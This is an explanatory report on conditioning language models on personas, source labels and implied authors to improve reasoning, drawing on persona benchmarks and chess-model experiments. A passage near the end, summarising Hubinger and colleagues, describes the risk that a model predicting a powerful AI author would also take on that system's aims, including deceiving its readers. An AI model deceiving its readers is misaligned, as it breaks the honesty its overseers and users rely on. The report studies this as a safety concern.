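# Conditioning Language Models on Personas and Authors to Improve Their Reasoning

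## What it means to condition a language model on an author

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing by people of every level of knowledge and care, so it learns to continue the work of poor reasoners as well as good ones. Conditioning a model on an author means supplying a context that makes one kind of writer more probable. If the context points to a careful or expert writer, the model might reason better than it otherwise would.

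On a health forum, under a post from someone with stiff hands, a likely reply to the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" is that a grandmother did the same and ended up with arthritis. A rheumatology textbook would more likely say that studies have found no such link. Both replies are made up for illustration, but *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) put the question to GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, which answered that you may develop arthritis. The paper calls this kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is highly likely given the training text. Many people believe the story about knuckles and repeat it in writing, so the wrong answer was a good prediction of what people write.

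Such an error does not show that the model lacks the right answer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a later version of GPT-3 a short story in which a character called Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the story described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects both to fall at the same rate. When it described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. These are two samples picked to illustrate a point, but they show that one model can produce both the correct physics and the common mistake, and that which one it gives as Pat's prediction can depend on how Pat is described.

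### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), with the context to the right of the bar. To generate text, the system picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. In pre-training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next in the source document more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Pre-training rewards true statements only to the extent that the people who wrote the documents made them.

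Conditioning a language model, in the sense used in conditional probability, means changing its predictions by changing the context while its parameters stay fixed. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) warn against picturing one person behind the predictions. A prompt produces a distribution over "the ways any person could continue that prompt", and they describe GPT-3 as resembling a superposition of authors. On this reading, which can be called the author mixture, the output is an average over possible authors, weighted by how probable each is given the context. In their example, GPT-3 often followed a request to translate a French sentence with a second French sentence, and many documents that begin that way do continue in French.

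Most people never use a base model. Developers first post-train it, which means training it further on demonstrations of good answers, human preferences between answers, or answers marked by an automatic check. The result is usually an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests in a dialogue. Verifiable-reward training is a kind of post-training that has become especially important for mathematics and code. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes whatever led to the correct ones more likely.

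Before post-training became standard, developers could turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant with a prompt alone. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, describes a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. The base model then continued a fifteenth in the same manner. Post-training makes such a prompt unnecessary by changing the default author, the kind of author a model writes as when the prompt names none. In present-day assistants, the default author is the Assistant character.

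### Four ways to condition on an author

Some prompts imply an author without describing one. A cue is any feature of a prompt that makes one kind of author more probable, such as its spelling, its layout or the quality of the code already in it. Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions in a plain question-and-answer layout, in a chat between two users with screen names, and in a blog post. The share of answers that avoided asserting anything false was 20.4% in the plain layout, 47.5% in the chat and 35.7% in the blog post. Part of the increase came about because fewer answers were informative, but the share that was both true and informative also rose somewhat, from 18.2% to 23.3% in the chat and 24.0% in the blog post. So an informal setting does not always lead to worse reasoning, even though the forum example suggests it does.

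An explicit persona states who the author is. An expert persona tells the model that it is an expert or should answer as one, and a low-skill persona tells it to answer as someone with little knowledge or ability. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used both kinds on nine instruction-tuned models, with prompts ranging from "You are an expert in math" to descriptions of an uneducated person. The method suits instruction-tuned models because post-training has taught them to act on such sentences. A base model treats the same sentence as text to continue, and what the sentence implies depends on the documents in which people write that way.

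Implied and explicit conditioning are not always easy to tell apart. Reynolds and McDonell wrote a translation prompt in which "the masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase", so the expert appears as a character in the text and the model receives no instruction. On the larger of the two GPT-3 models they tested, this prompt scored 32.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while their reproduction of OpenAI's own prompt without examples scored 18.7. The masterful translator probably helped mostly by making the task clear, since a bare prompt consisting of the word "French", the phrase, and then the word "English" scored 33.3, and many of the failures under OpenAI's prompt were cases where the model had not attempted a translation. On the smaller model, the translator prompt scored 26.5 and the bare prompt 23.5, so describing the translator as skilled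 may have had some effect. It is generally hard to isolate the effect of an implied author, because a sentence that changes the author usually changes other things about the prompt too.

A more direct method is to label each training document with information about its source. The model learns what kind of text follows each label, and developers can then choose a label to put before a question. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of the source above each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without one. Questions then got slightly better answers when they came with an address suited to the task, even a made-up one. The same addresses raised the average over ten tests by only 0.1 points for a model trained without such labels. *URLs Help,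 Topics Guide* (2025) found that web addresses sped up learning, but labels that scored a document's educational quality made no noticeable difference.

Post-training can also act as conditioning. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that each training example is evidence about who is writing. On this view, when developers reward a thoughtful answer, they raise the probability of the kinds of author who would have written it, in other contexts as well. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view, that post-training does nothing else, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

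A prompt that only describes an author adds no facts about the problem and doesn't change the model's parameters. If it improves an answer, the model must already have had the ability. Drawing out an existing ability is called elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new one. Marks and colleagues give the example of base models, which have read good and bad code and can write either, though good code is "not always the most probable" continuation. Elicitation and teaching are harder to tell apart when training changes the parameters, as it does with labels and post-training. The same essay cites evidence that models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but also that small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

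### What counts as better reasoning

In this report, reasoning quality is measured by accuracy, freedom from systematic bias, and calibration. Accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that the model gets right. Systematic bias means errors in a predictable direction, as when an irrelevant number in the question pulls an estimate towards itself. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Among the answers a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

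A cue could change one of these without changing the others. An expert persona might make a model sound surer without changing its accuracy, which would worsen its calibration. A cautious persona might lead it to withhold doubtful answers, which would make its remaining answers more reliable even though it solves no more problems than before. Most tests of personas, including the one by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, measure only accuracy.

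All three differ from an answer that people or other models prefer. Researchers often have a second language model grade open-ended answers, and presentation affects the grades it gives. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on both model-graded answers and accuracy. On MT-Bench, where a model grades responses to open-ended requests out of ten, detailed expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including a 0.40-point rise in the category labelled "reasoning". On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest.

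The two benchmarks pose different tasks, so the contrast does not prove that the judge was wrong about any particular answer. But Hu and colleagues offer a plausible account of what it rewarded. In one of their examples, an expert-writer persona added a subject line, a courteous opening and a numbered list to a draft email, and the score rose from 7 to 9. Those changes do improve an email, but when the same polish raises an argument's score, it misleads readers, who will naturally take a higher "reasoning" score to mean better reasoning. On science questions, according to Hu and colleagues, the expert persona supplied no new knowledge, only a more structured answer that was closer to the format the judge rewarded.

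### Raising performance and lowering it

If a context can make a careful author more probable, it can also make a careless one more probable. Raising and lowering performance need separate tests, because lowering it is much easier. A model that can solve a problem can also produce a wrong answer when the context makes one likely, but it can only perform above its default if it has ability that its default author does not use. A wide gap between an expert persona and a low-skill persona is therefore poor evidence of improvement, since the expert persona may do no better than the default.

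Luz de Araujo and colleagues measure the two separately. Expertise advantage is the accuracy with an expert persona minus the accuracy with no persona. For personas with different levels of education, they use fidelity, which compares the expected ranking of the personas with their actual ranking on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Suppose a model scores 70% with no persona, 70% as a graduate and 60% as someone who left school at eleven. Fidelity is then 1, even though the graduate persona is no more accurate than no persona. In their experiments, accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percentage points with each step up in education.

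Personas that should make no difference, such as a name or a favourite colour, can also lower accuracy. With the worst such persona for each task, accuracy fell significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the problem, but some of the fall under a low-skill persona may still come from simply adding a sentence to the prompt. A fair test therefore needs an irrelevant persona as a control, as well as a prompt with no persona.

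In older results on GPT-3, whether conditioning on a careful author helps depends on the baseline. Of the prompts Lin and colleagues tried, the one that produced the most truthful answers introduces a Professor Smith, who is told to research each answer, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. With it, 58.1% of answers were truthful, against 20.4% for the plain question-and-answer layout. But "I have no comment" counts as truthful. When only answers that were both true and informative counted, the Professor Smith prompt scored 21.4%, the plain layout 18.2%, and the question alone 23.4%. The careful author therefore did about three points better than the plain layout but two points worse than the question alone. A prompt in the voice of a conspiracy theorist scored 10.9%, far below both baselines. Soon afterwards, post-trained models such as OpenAI's InstructGPT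 did better on the test than the original GPT-3, so the room for a prompt like Professor Smith's to improve answers was partly specific to that model.

A helpful label sometimes changes accuracy more than a harmful one does. With the labelled model of Gao and colleagues, the address of a trivia site raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 54.7% to 60.9%. The address of the message board 4chan lowered it to 53.6%, a difference small enough to be noise in a sample of 1,000 questions. On a set of easy school science questions, the loss was larger, at 2.9 points compared with a gain of 1.1.

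How useful this idea is depends on two questions. The first is whether conditioning on a careful or expert author improves reasoning, on the three measures and against a fair baseline. The second is whether the effect shrinks or grows as models become more capable. The effect could grow, because a stronger model can distinguish authors more finely and has better ones to imitate, or shrink, if the model's default author already reasons carefully and a cue can add little. Among the models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested, size made no significant difference to the gain from a fixed expert persona, but personas tailored to the individual question worked better in the larger models.

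## The theory: why an implied author could change the reasoning, and what limits it

The improvement from a cue depends on how much it changes each author's probability and how much better the authors it favors reason than the ones they displace. Writing the author mixture as a formula separates these two quantities, which makes it easier to see why the gain might grow as models improve and might later shrink.

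### The author mixture as a formula

Let x be the prompt, y a possible continuation, and a an author who might be writing that continuation. Then

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | a, x)

where Σₐ means adding up over all possible authors. The term p(a | x) is the probability, given the prompt, that a is the one writing. Call it the author's weight; the weights of all the authors add up to 1. The term p(y | a, x) is the probability that this author would continue with y. An answer is therefore probable when probable authors would give it.

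A cue in the prompt works mainly by changing the weight on each possible author. By Bayes' rule, the weight on author a given prompt x, p(a | x), is proportional to p(a) · p(x | a), where p(a) is how common such authors are in the training text and p(x | a) is how likely they are to produce text like the prompt. If a feature appears six times as often in careful writers' documents as in other writers' documents, it multiplies the odds of a careful author by six. A feature that is equally common in both leaves the odds unchanged, even if it sounds flattering.

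*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, with an integral in place of the sum. Its hidden variable covers a writer's beliefs, goals and emotions as well as identity. The paper also gives a reason to expect a base model to come close to the formula. Pre-training minimises the average of −log p(next piece of text) over the training documents, and the distribution that makes this average smallest is the distribution of the documents themselves. Many different people wrote those documents, so a perfect predictor would output the mixture's probabilities. Real models only approximate this, and the argument is weakest for prompts unlike anything in the training text.

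Andreas uses an example to show why predicting text well requires some understanding of its author. Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". The claim is presumably false and hardly anyone believes it, but to continue the sentence plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believed it would believe.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

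Andreas tested this idea in a world small enough to check every statement. He imagined an encyclopedia in which each article has one author and lists ten simple propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A third of the authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third, called O-type, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent neural network, an older design than the one behind today's language models, to predict them. The training data did not include the authors' types.

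Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the thirds in the training data. A network that blended the three types at every line would have produced mostly mixed articles, so each article from this network reflected a single author type, which varied between articles.

Andreas also used a simple linear classifier to identify an article's author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. It was 98% accurate on articles the network had not seen. He then set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles, and 89% of the propositions it generated were A-type, while the rest were O-type. This last result is the most useful of the three for the theory because it shows that changing the network's representation of the author, without changing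 its parameters, changes what it writes.

The encyclopedia is much simpler than real text, though. Its authors fall into three distinct types and list beliefs without reasoning. Andreas reviews a somewhat more realistic case, a 2017 experiment with a network trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. But a reviewer's attitude shows in almost every sentence, while how carefully someone reasons is harder to see from a short passage and can vary within one document.

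Andreas says that real models infer authors much less cleanly than his toy network did. In one of his examples, a version of GPT-3 continued a story whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died. In the next sentences, the narrator explained that their mother always used to make it for them. An author with consistent beliefs would not have written both.

### From prompt programming to role play

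In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell applied this idea to writing prompts. If a model might continue a prompt as any plausible author would, a good prompt has to rule out the continuations the user does not want as well as allow the one they do. They suggested describing a familiar situation. For example, a conversation between a teacher and a student implies a thorough and critical explanation, and they thought it would keep those qualities more stable than asking for them directly. GPT-3 might answer a direct request with a comic dialogue in which one speaker keeps telling the other that they are wrong. They based this advice on experience with GPT-3 and did not measure the effect.

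An influential 2022 online essay generalized the idea by describing a language model as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. It compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to objects that move according to those laws. The same laws govern a ball whether it is aimed well or badly. On this view, a wrong answer from one character is weak evidence about what the model could produce through another.

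Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted this vocabulary but warned that the word "role" can mislead. It suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance, whereas a base model in a dialogue starts with a distribution over characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits all its previous answers. If the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. So the model had not settled on an object beforehand, although a system that wrote one down in hidden notes would have.

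A persona prompt works like the first few questions of that game. "You are a doctor" excludes many authors, but it still fits careful doctors, hurried doctors, doctors in television scripts and people who pretend to be doctors online. Kang and colleagues make the same point about short lists of personal traits. Such a list fits many people, so two runs from the same list can produce two different people even if the model makes no mistake.

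The model keeps narrowing the range of likely authors as it writes its answer, because each new token becomes part of the context. A careful first step is evidence of a careful author, so it makes a careful second step more likely, while a sloppy first step makes one less likely. Over a long answer, a cue's influence could therefore build up, or the later text could outweigh it.

### One function, many authors

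An obvious objection to describing a language model as a mixture of authors is that the model is one learned function with one set of parameters. Nobody put a collection of authors into it, and it need not go through a list of authors to compute the next token. The mixture could then be just a description people apply to the model, with no bearing on how it works.

The usual reply is that the mixture describes the model's predictions, not its internal parts. Shanahan and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that simulacra are represented inside the model. The formula is a rule of probability that holds exactly for any collection of documents, however one sorts their authors into types. Any function that predicts those documents well must output probabilities close to those of the mixture, whatever calculation it uses.

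This reply seems right to me in substance, but it also weakens the theory.

If the formula fits any body of text that a model predicts well, it cannot show by itself that a cue will improve an answer. Whether it does depends on whether careful writers leave recognisable traces in their text and whether the model has learned to use them. The authors are also not independent, because one function produces all their text, and a gap in what that function can do will affect every one of them.

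Another difficulty, raised by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is that an author is too small a unit. What people write depends on their surroundings, so a model that predicts text well must also predict something about the world around the writer. The *a* in the formula is therefore better read as an author in a particular situation, with a date, a purpose and an audience. A physicist writing a textbook and the same physicist writing an April Fools' joke are two different values of *a*.

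The formula also fits some models better than others. Kang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on five collections of conversations. A model that captures the whole mixture of human speakers should assign real human replies about the same probability as its own. The base models came close to this, but the instruction-tuned models assigned very high probability to their own replies and much lower probability to human ones. Kang and colleagues argue that after instruction tuning, the author's personality largely stops depending on the context. They tested how well models imitate people in conversation, so their results do not show how much a cue can still change an instruction-tuned model's reasoning.

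### How much a cue can add

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the formula. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a common misconception favours the wrong one. Careful authors get it right 90% of the time and all other authors 30%. With no cue, careful authors have a weight of 20%, so the model's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42%.

A cue that favours careful authors by 6 to 1 changes the odds of a careful author from 1:4 to 6:4, a weight of 60%, and accuracy becomes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%. The most probable answer also changes from wrong to right. Developers often have a system output its most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, and such a system would go from always wrong to always right on this question. A cue only slightly stronger than 2 to 1 would have been enough, because the right answer becomes the most probable once careful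 authors have more than a third of the weight. If the right answer had already been the most probable without a cue, even the 6 to 1 cue would not have changed the system's output.

With two groups of authors, the gain in accuracy is the change in the weight of careful authors multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups. In the example, that is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 points. Changing one number at a time gives very different gains from the same cue:

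| Case | Weight of careful authors | Accuracy of careful authors | Accuracy of other authors | Overall accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% → 60% | 40% | 30% | 32% → 36% | 4 points |
| Stronger base model | 20% → 60% | 90% | 30% | 42% → 66% | 24 points |
| Stronger model after post-training | 90% → 98% | 90% | 30% | 84% → 89% | 5 points |

The weak model gains little from a cue because its imitation of a careful author is barely more accurate than its imitation of anyone else. The post-trained model also gains little, because it already writes as a careful author nearly all the time. If models develop in the order of the table, the effect of a cue grows and then shrinks. But they may not follow that order on every task. A new and harder kind of problem could widen the difference between careful and careless authors again, or post-training may not have made careful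 authors the default for it.

The example also helps explain why an assistant's performance is easier to lower than to raise. Suppose a cue counts against careful authors by 6 to 1. In the stronger base model, accuracy falls from 42% to about 32%, a loss of 10 points compared with a possible gain of 24. In the post-trained model, it falls from 84% to 66%, a loss of 18 points compared with a possible gain of 5.

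### What the model itself can do

For a real model, p(y | a, x) describes the model's imitation of an author, which can be much worse than the author's own work. This is why careful authors are right only 40% of the time in the first row of the table. An expert's tone is also likely to be easier to imitate than an expert's accuracy, so an expert cue is probably most likely to harm calibration in a weak model.

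A persona cannot supply facts that the model never learned. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which says that France are the champions. They interpret this as role-playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018. Making that person more knowledgeable would not help, because the model was never trained on the 2022 result.

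A model's reasoning is also limited by computation. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, whereas standard planning methods search through many branches for as long as the problem requires. Andreas points out that a network of fixed depth cannot, in general, reproduce such a search. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation, and Reynolds and McDonell recommend prompts that encourage this. But they warn that the steps have to come before the answer, since reasoning written afterwards can only rationalise it.

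In one of their own examples, they gave GPT-3 the function f(x) = x · x, asked for f(f(3)), and added a sentence about solving the problem in steps. The right answer is 81. GPT-3 wrote 27 in its first line, correctly worked out that f(3) is 9, and then gave 27 again. GPT-3 is an old model and the problem is easy, but the example shows that text can have the layout of careful working without the calculation that normally goes with it.

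Careful people show their working, so a cue that implies a careful author may improve accuracy simply by making the answer longer. The gain would be real, but a plain request to work step by step might produce it just as well. A model that already writes out its working would gain little from either. The implied author still matters, because, as Hubinger and colleagues argue, if a model is predicting a reasoner, its steps are only as trustworthy as that reasoner.

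### Claiming expertise and having it

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. A user can ask such a system what happens if the camera shows a diamond in a vault, but not what happens if the diamond is really there. Similarly, a prompt can include the claim that its author is an expert, but the model can use that claim only as evidence, and how strong the evidence is depends on who writes such claims.

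Experts seldom write sentences such as "I am a leading expert", which also appear in advertisements, online arguments and fiction. A paper in topology normally starts with definitions, and its author's competence shows in how the author uses them. For a base model, a paragraph of competent work might therefore be a stronger cue than a claim of competence. Training data now probably also includes prompts that people have written for language models. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a model might treat an unlikely text as a prompt and predict how the prompt would continue. People do write "You are a world-class mathematician" in prompts, and the sentence is weak evidence that a mathematician will write what follows.

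Hubinger and colleagues give an example with text-davinci-003, a post-trained GPT-3.5 model from OpenAI. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there is no single solution. The alignment problem is that of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. When the heading also described the document as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation that works on the problem, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues note that this shows only that the model was predicting an article that claims to solve the problem. The output might or might not have been the model's best attempt. They ran each prompt once, so the example illustrates the difficulty but does not measure it.

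Reynolds and McDonell got a similar result with a story about a machine that finds the person best qualified to answer a question. The question was what humanity should do to make sure that advanced AI is aligned. The narrator had expected a philosopher or a computer scientist, but the machine's screen showed Elon Musk's name. A famous person is a plausible choice in a story, even when a specialist would give a better answer.

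Hubinger and colleagues expect that more evidence can solve most of this problem. A prompt could include detailed reviews by other specialists, reports from reliable news sources, or signs that the document did not appear on 1 April. Labeling each training document with its source and date would help too, although the labels can also be wrong.

### Errors that experts share

Even a perfect imitation of an expert includes the expert's mistakes. In Andreas's encyclopedia, conditioning on an A-type author produces everything that A-type authors believe, true or not. Until the 1980s, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. They later accepted that a bacterium causes many of them. A model that predicted what a careful physician would write in 1975 would confidently give the wrong cause.

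Under the formula, if careful authors are wrong as often as everyone else, a cue has no effect on accuracy, however far it moves the weights. If they are wrong more often, the cue lowers accuracy. Suppose careful authors get a question right 40% of the time and others 60%. The 6-to-1 cue from the earlier example would lower accuracy from 56% to 48%. This could happen with questions where training in a field encourages a particular mistake. Averaging over many authors can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, as experiments with chess-playing models suggest, but it cannot remove an error that they all make. Whether an expert cue reduces a bias therefore depends partly on whether human experts have the same bias.

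### Beyond the best human author

The last limit applies to models that could do better than any person. The best prediction of what a human expert would write is expert-level human work, even if the model is capable of more. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model predicting only present-day authors would not show any superhuman ability it had, because none of those authors could plausibly show it.

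If a user tries to get around this by asking for work better than any human could produce, the most probable author may not be human. Hubinger and colleagues give chess as an example. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. As AI systems improve and more of their writing enters the training data, a request for outstanding work becomes a stronger cue for an AI author. In one of their samples, text-davinci-002, another GPT-3.5 model, wrote an article about the future of AI. When they then had it complete the words "This article was written by", it named "an AI writer". They add that post-training might have made this model more inclined to describe itself as an AI.

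If only accuracy mattered, an AI author could be an advantage, as it would be in chess, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about safety. A model that predicts a powerful AI system also predicts that system's aims, which could include deceiving the people who read its output. They conclude that careful conditioning might safely reach the level of the best conceivable human or group of humans, but not go beyond it. They also advise against asking for more than the model can do, since an exaggerated request makes an AI author more probable without adding ability. They suggest trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the answers no longer improve.

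This ceiling applies to models trained to predict text, and other kinds of training need not impose it. Verifiable-reward training, for instance, rewards a correct answer whether or not any human would have written it. A model trained this way could learn to reason better than every author in its training data. Prompting it to write as a human expert might then lead it to imitate someone who reasons less well than it does by default.

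## Models trained with the author's skill or source labelled

The theory is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody has measured how well each author reasons. It is easier to test on chess, because websites publish large collections of games with the players' ratings, and a strong chess program can evaluate any move. Researchers can therefore train a small language model on game records, knowing the skill of every player who produced them, and then measure how well the model plays.

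The ratings usually follow the Elo system, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of their games. Players with equal ratings should score 50% each, and a player who scores 75% is performing about 193 points above their opponents' rating.

### Inferring skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from the written moves alone, with no picture of the board, no rules and no ratings. The larger model, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, all had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games from memory.

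A beginner and a master often choose different moves in the same position, so estimating the player's skill should help a model predict moves. Karvonen looked for such an estimate by training a linear probe, a simple classifier like the one Andreas used on his toy encyclopedia. The probe used the model's internal state between the 25th and 35th turns to classify the player as rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model. The same kind of probe was right 69.3% of the time on an untrained network with random parameters, so some evidence of skill is easy to read off the moves.

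The task was fairly easy because it left out the players in between. Karvonen also used a probe to predict players' actual ratings, most of which lay between 1550 and 1900. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained network.

A probe can find information that the model does not use, so Karvonen also changed the model's internal state and measured the effect on its play. Karvonen computed a direction that represents skill by subtracting the average state in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong players. This direction was then added to or subtracted from the model's state while it played the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, which plays at roughly 1300. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives win rates over 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a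 win.

| Start of the game | Model | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Larger | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Normal | Smaller | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| After 20 random moves | Larger | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| After 20 random moves | Smaller | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal starting position, adding skill raised the larger model's win rate by less than 3 points, while subtracting skill lowered it by almost 58. Karvonen suggests that there was little room to improve because the average player in the training data was rated 1690, which is better than the model can play. The model was already predicting the moves of players stronger than itself, so adding skill could not give it moves it was unable to find.

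In the games with random openings, the first moves look like the work of very weak players, and Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. The model then played badly. Adding the skill direction, which changes the model's estimate of the player's skill, more than doubled the larger model's win rate. So at least part of the bad play seems to have come from the model predicting what a weak player would do next, even though it could have played better.

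The direction that Karvonen added might have offset some of the strangeness of a random board as well as the low estimate of skill, since strong players' games tend to reach more orderly positions than weak players' games. The win rate stayed well below the 69.6% from a normal start, perhaps because the positions were still unfamiliar. Karvonen reports the best result from several choices of where and how strongly to change the state, which makes the figures a little too high, although a direction taken from the probe worked almost as well on the random boards, at 42.2%.

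The larger model gained more. Its win rate rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2 for the smaller one. Karvonen thinks the larger model may have had more unused ability. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the author-mixture account, which predicts that the gain grows with ability in models that do not yet write as a skilled author by default.

### Asking for a rating

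Karvonen's models had to infer a player's skill, whereas Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, put the players' ratings before the moves. Their system, Allie, is a 355-million-parameter language model trained on 91 million fast Lichess games, with roughly the same number from each band of 100 rating points.

A separate label for every rating would have left few games per label, and it would have hidden the fact that 1500 is closer to 1505 than to 2000. Allie has only two learned labels instead, one for a weak player rated 500 and one for a strong player rated 3000, and each player's label is a blend of the two. For a rating k, the label is

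e(k) = γ · e(weak) + (1 − γ) · e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500.

A 1500-rated player's label is a mix of 60% weak and 40% strong, and a 2500-rated player's is 20% weak and 80% strong. A user can request any strength in between by setting k.

Zhang and colleagues tested how closely Allie played to the rating it was given by having several versions of it play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The basic version received its opponent's rating as its own and drew each move at random from its predicted probabilities. If the rating label had worked perfectly, this version would have broken even against opponents of every rating. It performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100 and stayed roughly level with its opponents up to about 2100, but fell behind above that. Against players rated around 2500 it performed at 2136, and it scored only 11.1% against those above 2400. On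 average, its performance differed from its opponents' ratings by 127 points. An older system with a separate network for each band of human ratings did no better, with an average difference of 146 points.

In these games the requested rating rose with the opponent's strength, so the results do not isolate the label's effect. Another version of Allie had its requested rating fixed at 2500. Against opponents rated around 1100, it performed at 1799, 665 points better than the version with a requested rating of 1100. But it also always played its most probable move, and among weaker players that change alone can raise performance by hundreds of points. At the top level, where both versions had about the same requested rating, playing the most probable move raised performance only from 2136 to 2260.

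Adding search closed the rest of the gap. Allie also learned from the results of human games to predict who will win from a given position. It can use these predictions in Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations before each move and favours those that end well. With 50 trial continuations per move, Allie performed at 2318 against the 2500-rated players. Zhang and colleagues then kept the average at 50 but gave more trials to positions where the model predicted that a person would think for longer. Performance rose to 2528, and the average difference from opponents' ratings fell to 49 points.

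Allie learned only from human games, so the label could select a strong player's preferences among moves but could not supply the calculation that such a player does before moving. This is the computing limit described earlier. A larger network would probably not have helped much, because doubling the number of parameters raised the share of human moves that Allie predicted correctly by only 0.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to a shortage of data.

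### Averaging players instead of choosing one

A model can also play better than the players in its training data without any label. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on chess games from Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The models never saw the ratings. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how a model picks a move from its predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, while close to 0 it nearly always picks the most probable move.

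At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, on a rating system similar to Elo. Both were therefore rated above every player they had learned from. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The explanation assumes that a model that has learned from k players reproduces the average of their move probabilities, which is the same kind of mixture as the author mixture, with equal weights. If the model draws moves from that average, its expected result is the average of the players' expected results, so it cannot be higher than the best player's. Choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the players, which can beat any one of them.

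Suppose a position has one good move and two blunders. Anna plays the good move 40% of the time and the first blunder 60% of the time. Ben also plays the good move 40% of the time, but otherwise plays the second blunder. Their average gives the good move 40% and each blunder 30%. A model that samples from this average plays the good move 40% of the time, the same as Anna or Ben, but one that picks the most probable move plays it every time.

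Now suppose a label identifies the player as Anna. The most probable move is then her blunder, and the model is always wrong. A cue that picks out one person removes the disagreement that the vote depends on, so it helps only if that person is good enough to make up for the loss. A cue for a large group of competent people selects for skill and still averages over many people. By this reasoning, a prompt that suggests a good textbook might do better than one that names a single brilliant author, though the chess experiments did not test this.

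The vote also works only if the players make different mistakes. If Anna and Ben both favoured the first blunder, it would win. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the model capped at 1500 failed. In positions that occur often enough to compare, the players' choices became less varied as the cap rose. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. Perhaps the 2000-rated player has knowledge that the 1500-rated player lacks and that averaging cannot produce. This is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only three models.

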